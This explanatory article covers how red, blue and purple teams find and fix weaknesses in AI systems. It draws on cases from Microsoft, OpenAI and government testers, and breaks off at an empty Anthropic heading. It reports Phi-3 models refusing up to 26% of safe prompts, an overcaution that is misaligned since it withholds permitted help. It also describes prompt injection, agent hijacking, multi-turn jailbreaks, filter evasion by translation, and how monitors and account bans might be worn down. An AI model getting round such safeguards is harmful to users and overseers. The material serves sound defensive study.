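# How red, blue and purple teams work together to secure AI systems

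## What the teams do, and what changes when the system is an AI model

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The blue team defends the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event up to then.

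After a red team finds a weakness, someone outside the team usually has to build a fix, put it into the live system and check that it works before the system is any safer. In purple teaming, named for the mixture of red and blue, attackers and defenders work together so that finding and fixing weaknesses are less separate. Whether this also gets weaknesses fixed sooner needs testing, which is harder for AI systems because it is often unclear when a weakness counts as fixed.

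### Red, blue and purple

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, partly to show the defenders what works. At AI companies, software now does some of the attacking, so the term has to cover programs as well as people.

A blue team builds protections, watches for attacks and responds to incidents. In a large organisation, the security operations centre (SOC), the staff who monitor alerts and start the response, does most of the watching. NIST defines *blue team* both as the defenders who face a red team in an exercise and as a visiting group that examines a customer's network and recommends repairs, sometimes before any red team arrives. From here on, the term refers only to the defenders.

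Purple teaming is red and blue teams sharing what they know, so that each attack leads to a tested defence. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021), a guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, sets out how a joint exercise runs on an ordinary network:

1. A coordinator presents the adversary and the technique to imitate.
2. The defenders say in advance what they expect to see: an alert, a log entry, perhaps nothing.
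3. The red team carries out the technique with its screen visible to everyone, and gives the exact time, the target and the address the attack comes from.
4. The blue team looks for traces by its normal procedure while someone records the result.
5. If the defenders missed the attack and can adjust their tools quickly, they do so, and the red team runs the technique again.

Everyone then moves on to the next technique. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4* extends the scope to attacks on machine-learning pipelines, model interfaces and training infrastructure.

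An exercise like this ends after hours, days or weeks, and the participants go back to their own departments. A standing purple team is a permanent unit with shared goals. SCYTHE also describes an intermediate option, a virtual team, whose members keep their separate jobs but come together whenever a new attack technique turns up. According to SCYTHE, most organisations use "purple team" as a verb, for running exercises, and the company wants them to use it as a noun, for a team.

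Practitioners do not follow any of this consistently. mnemonic's *Purple Team Part 1* reports finding no standard definition of purple teaming and says that organisations "often mean wildly different things" by the term. *Detection Alchemy*, the consultancy TrustedSec's account of its own service, centres on running attacks to build alerts from the traces they leave. TrustedSec says that purple teaming is not incident response, whereas SCYTHE invites incident responders to its exercises. SCYTHE is also inconsistent with itself. Its paper *The Purple Team* says that in the most common kind of purple team exercise, the red team attacks without telling the blue team, hands over a report, and returns later to repeat the attack. By SCYTHE's own framework, that is hardly joint work.

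The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs attack tests on large financial firms, defines purple teaming as a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team. Because this definition describes an activity, an organisation doesn't need a purple department to do it. A team's name is therefore a poor guide to how it works. A better guide is whether attackers and defenders share what they know during the work.

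### Who else takes part

On an ordinary network the blue team can often fix a problem itself, by writing a new alert or closing a port, but with an AI product it often can't. The product team, the engineers who build and own the product, controls what the model can access and how its output reaches users. Model trainers control the model's learned behaviour. Policy staff decide what the model should refuse, and the red team needs that standard to report a failure. Incident responders take charge once harm is under way.

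The list can grow much longer. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* tells organisations to set up channels between security, engineering, legal, ethics, communications and customer support before an incident, and to rehearse them. Majumdar and colleagues want domain specialists to judge what a fault would do in the real world. A red team that tests whether a model helps with weapons may need a chemist or a virologist to check whether an alarming answer is correct. Judging severity also takes this kind of knowledge, because a rate of wrong answers that is a nuisance in a trivia game is dangerous in a medical service.

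With so many people involved, someone has to be responsible for the repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how conventional security testers divide the work. The red team demonstrates the weakness and makes a fair case for its severity. The host organisation works with the red team to develop the mitigation (any change that removes the weakness or makes it harder to exploit), then puts it in place. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams have not yet shown the same commitment to coordination.

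### Why an AI weakness is hard to patch

When a conventional program fails, the responder reproduces the failure, traces it to a defect in the code, fixes the defect and checks that the failure is gone. Microsoft explains in a blog post on AI incidents that this routine doesn't work for a model, because the same prompt can produce different output the next time and no single line of code is at fault. The behaviour may come from training data, later fine-tuning, retrieved documents, the user's context, or some interaction of these, and an investigation may narrow the causes without isolating one.

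Prompt injection shows the difference most clearly. In this attack, instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads make it act against its user's wishes. An applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the user's input to the database in a form that it can never execute. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives both in one stream of text and predicts the next piece. Developers can reduce the risk by marking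 the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely and that system owners should plan for what remains.

In practice the people responding to an AI weakness choose among several quite different kinds of fix.

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that matches a pattern or that a classifier flags as harmful. Security or safety staff can usually add one without changing the model, and Microsoft expects the first blocks within an hour. But an attacker may be able to get past a filter by rephrasing a request. For this reason, David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Microsoft treats such lists as a stopgap.

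Retraining changes the behaviour itself. The model trainers are responsible for it, and Microsoft places model adjustments in the last stage of its response, over days or weeks. Retraining might also change any of the thousands of other things the model does.

A permission change limits what a successful attack can achieve but leaves the model as vulnerable as before. An assistant that reads email from strangers should not also have tools that nobody would give a stranger. David C favours this kind of protection because ordinary code enforces it whatever the model does. The product team has to make the change, and often has to give up a feature to do so. Cutting off a tool in an emergency is quick, but redesigning a product to work without it takes longer.

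One weakness can therefore have several repair dates. A company might add a filter on the first day, broaden it the next, and deploy a retrained model three weeks later. Each is a mitigation, so the company could truthfully report any of these dates as the day it responded.

Fixes can also break things. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, as it recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This was an ordinary product update, so it isn't evidence of how often security fixes misfire, but it shows that a change to trained behaviour can have effects its makers did not intend and did not catch before release. A security fix made by retraining carries the same risk, which is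 why Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to check every fix for new problems before they close the finding.

Confirming that a fix worked takes many attempts when the failure is rare. Suppose a prompt draws a forbidden answer once in a hundred attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it 100 times on an unrepaired model has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.99^100). It takes roughly 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of a fix, with tests under varied conditions, instead of a single round of testing.

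Ordinary computer systems can also have weaknesses that no patch fully removes. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that has no general cure, and to the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking specific known attacks, making attacks harder to carry out and layering other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, and recording the unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A team can then mark an individual attack as fixed without claiming to have fixed the whole class.

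### The model or the whole system

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two communities should merge. An AI product is a model wrapped in layers of conventional software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating a real adversary. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and the right controls around an insecure model can make the whole system secure.

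The paper's evidence that the communities have drifted apart is a review of 99 published papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its conventional software. The review covers only published work, and a company's red team may probe the software around a model every week without writing a paper about it.

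Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report flaws. On this view, treating AI security as part of cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They also describe a failure of coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

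Majumdar and colleagues, whose paper appeared two months earlier, also object that current practice focuses on flaws in the model and misses the system around it. For example, suppose a model obeys hidden instructions in 2 of every 100 malicious emails. In a product that can only draft replies for its user to approve, this would produce an occasional odd draft, but in one that can forward files on its own, it would cause a data breach. Testing the model alone would give the same 2% rate for both products.

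Their idea of a system, however, covers much more than software. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from inception, when the red team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all, to retirement, when leftover data can still leak. A dedicated blue team should work alongside the red team throughout. They also insist on a process for tracking findings, ranking them, fixing them and checking the fixes, because without it red teaming is only for show.

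Neither paper measures whether broader or merged teams find more weaknesses or fix them faster. The two are compatible on most points but differ on how far cybersecurity methods apply to AI. Majumdar and colleagues concede that the methods may not transfer, because AI behaviour is probabilistic and depends on its social setting. Some methods probably transfer better than others. Rules of engagement, the agreement made before a test about scope, conduct and reporting, work much the same for a chatbot as for a bank's network. Replaying an attack once to confirm a fix is less reliable for a chatbot, because its response to the same attack can vary.

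### How to time a response

Three measures recur in the cases, and they start and stop at different moments.

- **Time to detect** runs from the start of an attack or fault to the moment defenders notice it.
- **Time to contain** runs from detection to the moment the activity can do no further harm.
- **Time to mitigate** runs from the report of a weakness to a working fix in the live system.

Teams detect and contain activity that is already happening, but they can also mitigate a weakness that no real attacker has yet used. Organisations use different names and starting points for their time measurements, so two figures with similar labels may not be comparable. Microsoft, for instance, wants at least one containment step to be possible within 60 minutes of *declaring* an incident, which can be long after a team first notices something odd.

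Suppose a red team finds a weakness. If the teams work by handoff, the finding waits for a written report, an assessment, a repair, and then for the red team to have time to retest. If they work together, a defender and a product engineer might already be watching when the attack succeeds.

| Step | Handoff | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the report | 10 days | 0 days |
| Triage | 3 days | 1 day |
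| Building the fix | 5 days | 5 days |
| Retest | 4 days | 1 day |
| Total | 22 days | 7 days |

The 15 days that joint work saves are all waiting time. The engineers take just as long to build the fix, so the benefit depends heavily on the type of fix. If the repair were a 60-day retraining run, joint work would cut the total from 77 days to 62, saving about a fifth, compared with two thirds in the original example. The one-day retest is also optimistic for a fault that appears only now and then.

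The measured improvement also depends on when the clock starts. Time to mitigate starts with the report, so it leaves out the ten days before the finding was reported. By that measure, the handoff takes 12 days and joint work takes 7, which hides more than half of the improvement.

Averages can mislead even when everyone agrees on when timing starts and stops. In another invented example, five fixes took 1, 1, 2, 3 and 43 days. The mean is 10 days, although no fix took close to that long, and the median, the middle value, is 2. If the slowest fix had taken 23 days instead of 43, the mean would drop to 6, which looks like a broad improvement even though the other four fixes took just as long as before. The median would stay at 2 even if the slowest fix took a year, and the weakness that stays open for a year may be the one that matters most to an attacker. Both figures usually leave out weaknesses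 that nobody has fixed yet, because these have no repair time. That is a serious omission for AI systems, where some classes of weakness may stay open indefinitely. Exercises add other statistical problems, such as small numbers and defenders who know that a test is coming.

The organisations in the documented cases arrange the work in four main ways. The first is a handoff, as at Microsoft, where the red team reports a finding and another team fixes it without involving the red team further. The second is a regular loop with outside testers, in which specialists from a government body or another organisation attack successive versions of a system and the developer's own staff repair it between rounds. The third is an automated loop, in which software generates attacks and the successful ones feed directly into retraining or code repair. The fourth is a covert test followed by joint work,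 a sequence the European Commission has set out for large financial firms. The red team attacks for weeks without the blue team's knowledge, then both teams replay the attack together.

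## Microsoft: one team finds the weaknesses, another fixes them

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's AI models and products before release, and other staff fix the weaknesses it finds. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team in 2018 with security specialists, who probed machine-learning systems much as the company's testers probed its other software. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could cause harm through deliberate misuse or flaws missed in training. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a company feature from July 2024, Ray describes how the two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Together, the members spoke 17 languages.

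Siva Kumar recalls in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the team's attacks on earlier systems stopped working when GPT-4 arrived, and the team had to rebuild its tools. The team now also has a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist. Its members imitate people such as "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no special expertise found many of the most significant ways around a model's safeguards. Microsoft has a separate red team for conventional security. Pete Bryan, the AI Red Team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams work together increasingly closely because AI agents combine the risks each knows best.

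### How products reach the team

In 2023 Microsoft committed to independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment. Siva Kumar wrote in an April 2025 column for SC Media that the team had tested every flagship model on Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models), every flagship Copilot assistant and every release of Phi, the company's family of small language models.

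Most launches get a lighter check. Product staff answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also handled more than 450 "Sensitive Use" cases, which involve systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as in 2024. Most AI features therefore probably ship without a red-team operation of their own, although the periods differ and one operation may cover several products.

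In an episode of the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, compares the team to a car's indicator light. It warns of a problem, and the mechanics who fix it are the product team or the platform-security staff, who build protections for many products at once. Ray describes a step in between, in which the red team sends each issue to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which judges how serious it is before other specialists deal with it.

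### One finding, from attack to repair

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a white paper Microsoft released in January 2025, sets out the red team's scheme for describing a finding. One of its examples is a copilot that summarises a user's email.

| Part of the scheme | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A scammer who sends the user an email |
| Technique | Prompt injection: hidden text tells the copilot to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link |
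| Weakness | The model has trouble telling instructions from the data it is reading |
| Impact | A user who clicks the link may lose data or install malware |
| Mitigation | Left to the product team |

The last row reflects the team's rule. It identifies risks, and product teams, which have the resources for the work, develop the mitigations.

Real findings rarely fit one entry per row, because an attack may combine several techniques and exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one mitigation. For the email copilot, platform-security staff could supply a classifier that detects injected instructions, or "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text. Microsoft uses both. But only the copilot's engineers could decide that summaries should never contain links from an email. The two teams might then each own part of the fix, and someone would have to check that the parts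 work together.

Microsoft also tests for harmful content that a product produces when ordinary people use it normally. These cases involve no attacker to block, so the fix may have to change how the product responds to a reasonable question.

In a handoff, the written record of a finding may be all the engineers see of the attack. If it contains only the text of one malicious email, they may block that wording and miss the next version. Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the underlying pattern as well as the individual example. The record also needs the attack's success rate, so that the engineers know how many times to try the attack when they retest.

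For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, Microsoft's red team helped the Sensitive Uses reviewers identify the main risks, including prompt injection. Cowork's developers then ran their own evaluations and added protections. For example, the agent must ask before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The company reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks but gives no figures, and by its account the team that built the product also tested it.

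### Bing Chat: weekly contact between attackers and repairers

The red-teaming exercise for Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft built on GPT-4, was one of the few Microsoft cases in which the people who found weaknesses worked closely with the people who fixed them. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft, describes two rounds of the exercise.

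The first followed Microsoft's introduction to GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 specialists in fields such as law, policy, engineering and security probed the raw model without Microsoft safeguards. They also gave a few national security experts access and interviewed them about their findings. The aim at this stage was to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

In the second round, more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat itself, with its protections in place. Each week they tested the features and risks that mattered most, documented the results and worked with the measurement and mitigation teams on what to do next. They found risks that were not on the list from the raw model, and changed their priorities to investigate them. Their examples also became the starting point for larger sets of test prompts used to measure how often a failure occurs.

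Microsoft says that the experts spent hundreds of hours on the exercise and that their findings led to targeted mitigations before release. Neither account includes the number of weaknesses or the time to mitigate each one, so it is unclear whether weekly contact made repairs faster. The exercise also required many people, and a company that runs more than 100 operations a year could hardly assign 50 specialists to each.

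### The Phi-3 break-fix cycle

By 2024 Microsoft was using a repeated cycle of attack and retraining that needed less contact between the teams. Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how the company applied it to Phi-3, a family of language models small enough, at the lower end, to run on a phone. Newer models have long since overtaken Phi-3, so its scores are of historical interest only. The cycle had five stages:

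1. The training team collected examples of safe behaviour, partly from public datasets and partly from new data that addressed failures the red team had reported.
2. It trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary training data.
3. It ran standard tests of safety and quality and chose the most promising versions.
4. The red team, working independently of the trainers, attacked those versions.
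5. The test results and the red team's findings together showed which weaknesses remained, and the cycle began again.

The red team imitated two kinds of adversary, each using both single prompts and longer conversations. The unskilled adversary asked directly for harmful content, while the intermediate one disguised the request in a code or used a published jailbreak. In some conversations, GPT-4 played the unskilled adversary, and members of the red team played the intermediate one by hand, with methods such as Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. The team's PyRIT software generated prompts and scored the answers, and people checked the scores. The team chose its categories of harm from company policy, so they did not necessarily match the categories in the training data. This independence is useful because testers who start from the trainers' list are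 likely to miss the same harms the trainers missed.

Haider and colleagues report "several rounds" but give no exact number. After the cycle, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average across the harm categories, measured on prompts the red team had used.

The 75% is a relative reduction, so it could mean a drop from 40% harmful answers to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. Haider and colleagues warn that the underlying percentages are higher than normal use would produce, because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers.

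Two further problems limit the figure's value as evidence for repeated rounds. First, it compares models that had no safety training with models that had been through the whole cycle, so the first round may account for most of the improvement. Haider and colleagues say that repetition reduced many more risks than a single round typically can, but testing that claim would require a score after each round. Second, the prompts came from the same red team whose findings shaped the training data, and a model may learn to refuse familiar attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Attacks that the trainers had never seen would make a fairer test.

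Safety training also made the models refuse too many safe prompts. On a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts, but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. A comparable Llama 3 model from Meta did better than Phi-3-medium on both measures, refusing 81.5% and 2.4%. A product team that received only the red team's results would not see this problem, which is one reason to have the trainers run quality tests in the same cycle.

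In August 2024 Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, and the red team tested the largest in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. By then the model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But when the testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

The red team's 2025 white paper uses Phi-3 to support a broader argument about the cost of attacks. No system is completely secure against an attacker with enough resources, so defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A single round of red teaming tests the system only before it is repaired, so it misses any new risks the repairs introduce. The team therefore suggests that purple teaming, which applies attack and defence continually, may raise attackers' costs more than a single round of red teaming.

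Suppose the engineers behind the email copilot add a filter that catches hidden instructions in English. An attacker can get past it by translating the instructions. If the red team tries translation in the next round, the engineers can block that too, and the attacker has to find a harder method. Each round removes some of the easiest remaining attacks.

The argument is plausible, but the Phi-3 results don't test it directly. They measure how often a fixed set of prompts succeeds, whereas the argument is about how much effort a new success takes. To measure that, a company could record how many hours or attempts a skilled attacker needs after each round. The Phi-3 cycle also wasn't purple teaming in the full sense. The red team stayed independent and tested versions that the trainers had finished and selected, so Microsoft repeated the handoff between teams instead of removing it. Some of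 the benefit that people attribute to cooperation may therefore come from testing more than once.

### Should the attackers help with the repair?

Expert red teamers are what Ray calls "a limited resource", which is a strong practical reason to keep the red team separate. If a bioweapons specialist spends two months helping one product team build a filter, other products go without that expertise. A central team can also try an attack that worked on one product against others. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), which presents two free tools for engineers, notes that a prompt injection that works on one system will often work, with minor changes, on a customer service agent or a coding assistant.

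Independence also matters, because a red team with no stake in the release date or the design of the fix has less reason to call a weakness minor than a product manager with a deadline to meet. Westerhoff's team also informs senior executives directly, so a product team cannot hide the red team's findings.

The same announcement describes the drawbacks of keeping the teams separate. Microsoft says that by the time a red team reports a design problem, engineers have largely built the system and may have to redesign it. Lessons from one product's report tend not to reach other products. After an incident, most teams reproduce the failure and check the fix by hand, with no standard method. Interview research on AI red teaming describes a worse outcome, in which organisations ignore the findings altogether.

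A written report also loses context. The attacker may have tried 40 versions of an email before one worked, and an engineer could learn from the 39 failures where the existing defences hold. If only the successful version reaches the product team, the engineer has to rediscover the rest or guess, while someone who watched the attempts could ask the attacker about them.

The usual objection to closer cooperation is that red teamers who help design a fix will judge it too kindly. This could happen even if everyone is honest, because a tester who helped design a filter knows what it should catch and may test mostly for those attacks and overlook ones that nobody considered during the design.

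One member of the red team might advise the engineers on a fix, while a colleague who had no part in designing it does the retest. The engineers would get the context they need, and the person judging the fix would have no personal pride at stake. This takes more specialist time, and the colleague may share the adviser's habits and blind spots. If the red team has only one expert in a field, the second tester would have to come from outside. Microsoft has some access to outside experts. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.

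Keeping the red team out of the repair does not alone make the retest independent. Cowork's developers evaluated their own protections, and the Phi-3 result depended on prompts from the team whose findings had guided the training. Concern about bias therefore justifies having someone else run the final test with new attacks, but it is a weak reason to exclude the red team while engineers are still designing the fix. The size of the bias is unknown because Microsoft's accounts include no comparison between testers who advised on a fix and testers who did not.

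### Giving engineers the attacks

RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May 2026, lets engineers turn a finding into an automated test that runs whenever someone changes the product. This reduces the need for the red team at every retest. For the email copilot, a test could put a malicious message in a mailbox, request a summary and check whether the link appears. Engineers write and run the tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug. They can also try variants of the original attack, so a fix that blocks only one wording should fail.

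Because a model's behaviour varies, engineers can run the same test many times and set a pass mark. Microsoft's example is an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be lenient for a serious attack. If a malicious email succeeds one time in five and each attempt is independent, a scammer who sends ten has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). With too few runs, an agent can also pass by luck. One that behaves safely only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing an 80% test with ten runs. The engineers who built the fix may also choose the pass mark, so the worry about lenient judges applies to them too. A red team could address much of this by agreeing the pass mark and the number of runs when it reports the finding.

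The tool may save time in an actual response. Microsoft has used it to investigate reported vulnerabilities in its own products, and Siva Kumar told CyberScoop that it helped condense a week's worth of manual work. This is one person's recollection about one part of the process, without a comparison of repair times before and after the tool was introduced. Clarity, the other tool in the release, prompts a product team with questions about its design before anyone writes code. Microsoft traces its most expensive safety failures to decisions such as giving an agent access to a tool without considering what could go wrong. Microsoft is further automating the attacks themselves in Project Perception, which Channel Insider covers in *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security*.

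### The External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026 Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argues that no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires.

Through the first of EXTRA's two parts, Microsoft has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some labs study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, so the gifts may be fairly small. The labs do not have to test Microsoft products or deliver anything in return, so this part may improve the science of testing without producing findings for Microsoft's product teams.

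The second part is a network of outside specialists who can join the red team's operations. They could help with the shortage of experts and retest fixes that the internal team helped design. But a specialist in another country would be even further from the engineers who have to make the repair. Microsoft presents EXTRA as a way to expand research and testing, and the announcement includes no plan to add people to fix what the testers find. If the network succeeds, product teams will receive more findings, and some will wait longer to be fixed unless those teams also get more engineers.

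## OpenAI, Anthropic and government testers: outside attackers working with inside defenders

Outside testers can work closely with a company's engineers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did this with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The companies voluntarily gave them early versions of their systems, explained how the defences worked and put them in regular contact with technical staff. Both companies described the work on 12 September 2025. The only repair time in either account is for an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

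### Two flaws that looked harmless

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a remote computer. It can browse websites, run code and read from accounts the user connects, such as Google Drive. An attacker who takes control of it can therefore do much more than extract a forbidden answer.

CAISI had already spent more than a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, but attacking the security of a finished product was new. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's specialists used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version. They also used the agent itself to help look for weaknesses.

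The CAISI team found two conventional software vulnerabilities. At first, the team thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to.

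In their review of published red teaming, Sinha and colleagues found no attack that combined the two. A tester who looked only at the software would probably have reported two minor faults. If CAISI had sent OpenAI its first assessment and stopped there, the company's engineers would have had little reason to hurry.

CAISI reported the full attack immediately, and the one business day is counted from that report. It excludes the time CAISI spent searching, including the period when it thought the flaws were useless. OpenAI does not say which part of the attack it blocked. Blocking any one step stops a multi-step attack, so the engineers may only have had to fix some ordinary code, which is far easier than making a model resist hijacking in general.

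OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest either, although one would have taken little effort. If an attack works half the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts in a row would all fail on an unrepaired system only about one time in a thousand (0.5^10).

The repair looks like a very fast handoff, in which CAISI reported the problem and OpenAI fixed it. Cooperation probably helped more earlier, while CAISI was learning the system well enough to see how two apparently useless flaws could become dangerous.

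### UK AISI's rounds of attack and repair

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and for GPT-5, which came out in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get past the safeguards on many harmful requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of defense that the outside attackers had to beat. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a second model, the monitor, which reasons about whether the content is dangerous and can block it. Software and human reviewers also look for users who keep asking for dangerous material, and ban them. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught about 84% of what it should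 have caught, and about 35% of what it flagged was a false alarm.

In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers could discuss specific problems directly with technical staff. OpenAI also used the results to build special configurations for further tests.

The early rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, four rounds had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the new product. OpenAI patched all seven, but at that point had not yet given UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

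Over the whole period UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to three kinds of fix:

- **Product engineering.** UK AISI found configurations that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them.
- **Policy enforcement.** OpenAI corrected the way its systems applied its existing rules.
- **Classifier training.** OpenAI gave its classifiers extra training on particular weak points.

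The distinction matters because training a classifier won't help if the content never reaches it. A tester who can talk to the engineers has a better chance of working out which kind of problem they have found. But OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes of each kind it made or how long any of them took.

OpenAI also saved UK AISI's jailbreaks against the monitoring system as a test set for measuring improvements. This test alone would have the same weakness as Microsoft's Phi-3 result, which relied on familiar attacks, but UK AISI also kept devising new attacks between repairs.

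OpenAI also ran a more conventional exercise on the same product. Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs used a pre-release version of the web interface and submitted conversations they considered dangerous or worth a second look. Of 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The research organisation FAR.AI also spent 40 hours testing over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, each of which allowed attackers past some layers of protection but not all. The counts aren't a fair basis for ranking the methods because the groups had different tasks and put in different amounts of work.

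### How inside access saves time

When a system refuses an ordinary jailbreak attempt, the attacker has to guess which layer blocked it and why. OpenAI removed much of this guesswork for UK AISI.

| What UK AISI had | How it saves time | What a real attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased prototypes of safeguards | Testers can find a hole while engineers are still building | The released product, perhaps with that hole already closed |
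| "Helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed | Testers can study the monitor without first having to persuade the model to answer | A model that refuses and a monitor that blocks |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse | Testers know which answers count as failures | Guesswork about where the limits are |
| The monitor's written reasoning | Testers can see why an attempt failed and change that part | A refusal with little or no explanation |
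| Some safeguards and account bans switched off | Testers can examine one part at a time and keep their accounts | Every layer at once, and the risk of a ban |

The last row can make a big difference. Suppose a jailbreak takes 200 attempts to develop, and the company bans an account after 20 suspicious messages. UK AISI could make all 200 attempts from one account. A criminal would need ten accounts, and would have to keep the company from linking them.

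So a jailbreak that UK AISI finds in a day might take an outsider weeks to find, if they find it at all. But the test can also understate the risk, because real attackers may number in the thousands and have no deadline, and once one of them publishes a working method, the rest can copy it.

UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so its testing could not show how well bans work. OpenAI checked that separately by sending two days of other red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. This suggests that enforcement can catch people who attack intensively for two days, but it is weaker evidence that it would catch someone who spreads the work over months.

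According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI therefore expected that usage monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried this, and that the user would eventually be banned.

That is a useful opinion from people who had tried hard to break the system, but it comes without a before-and-after measurement. In its own short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI credits both companies with giving it the access it needed but includes no figures for the improvement.

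### Anthropic: patching an attack or redesigning the defence

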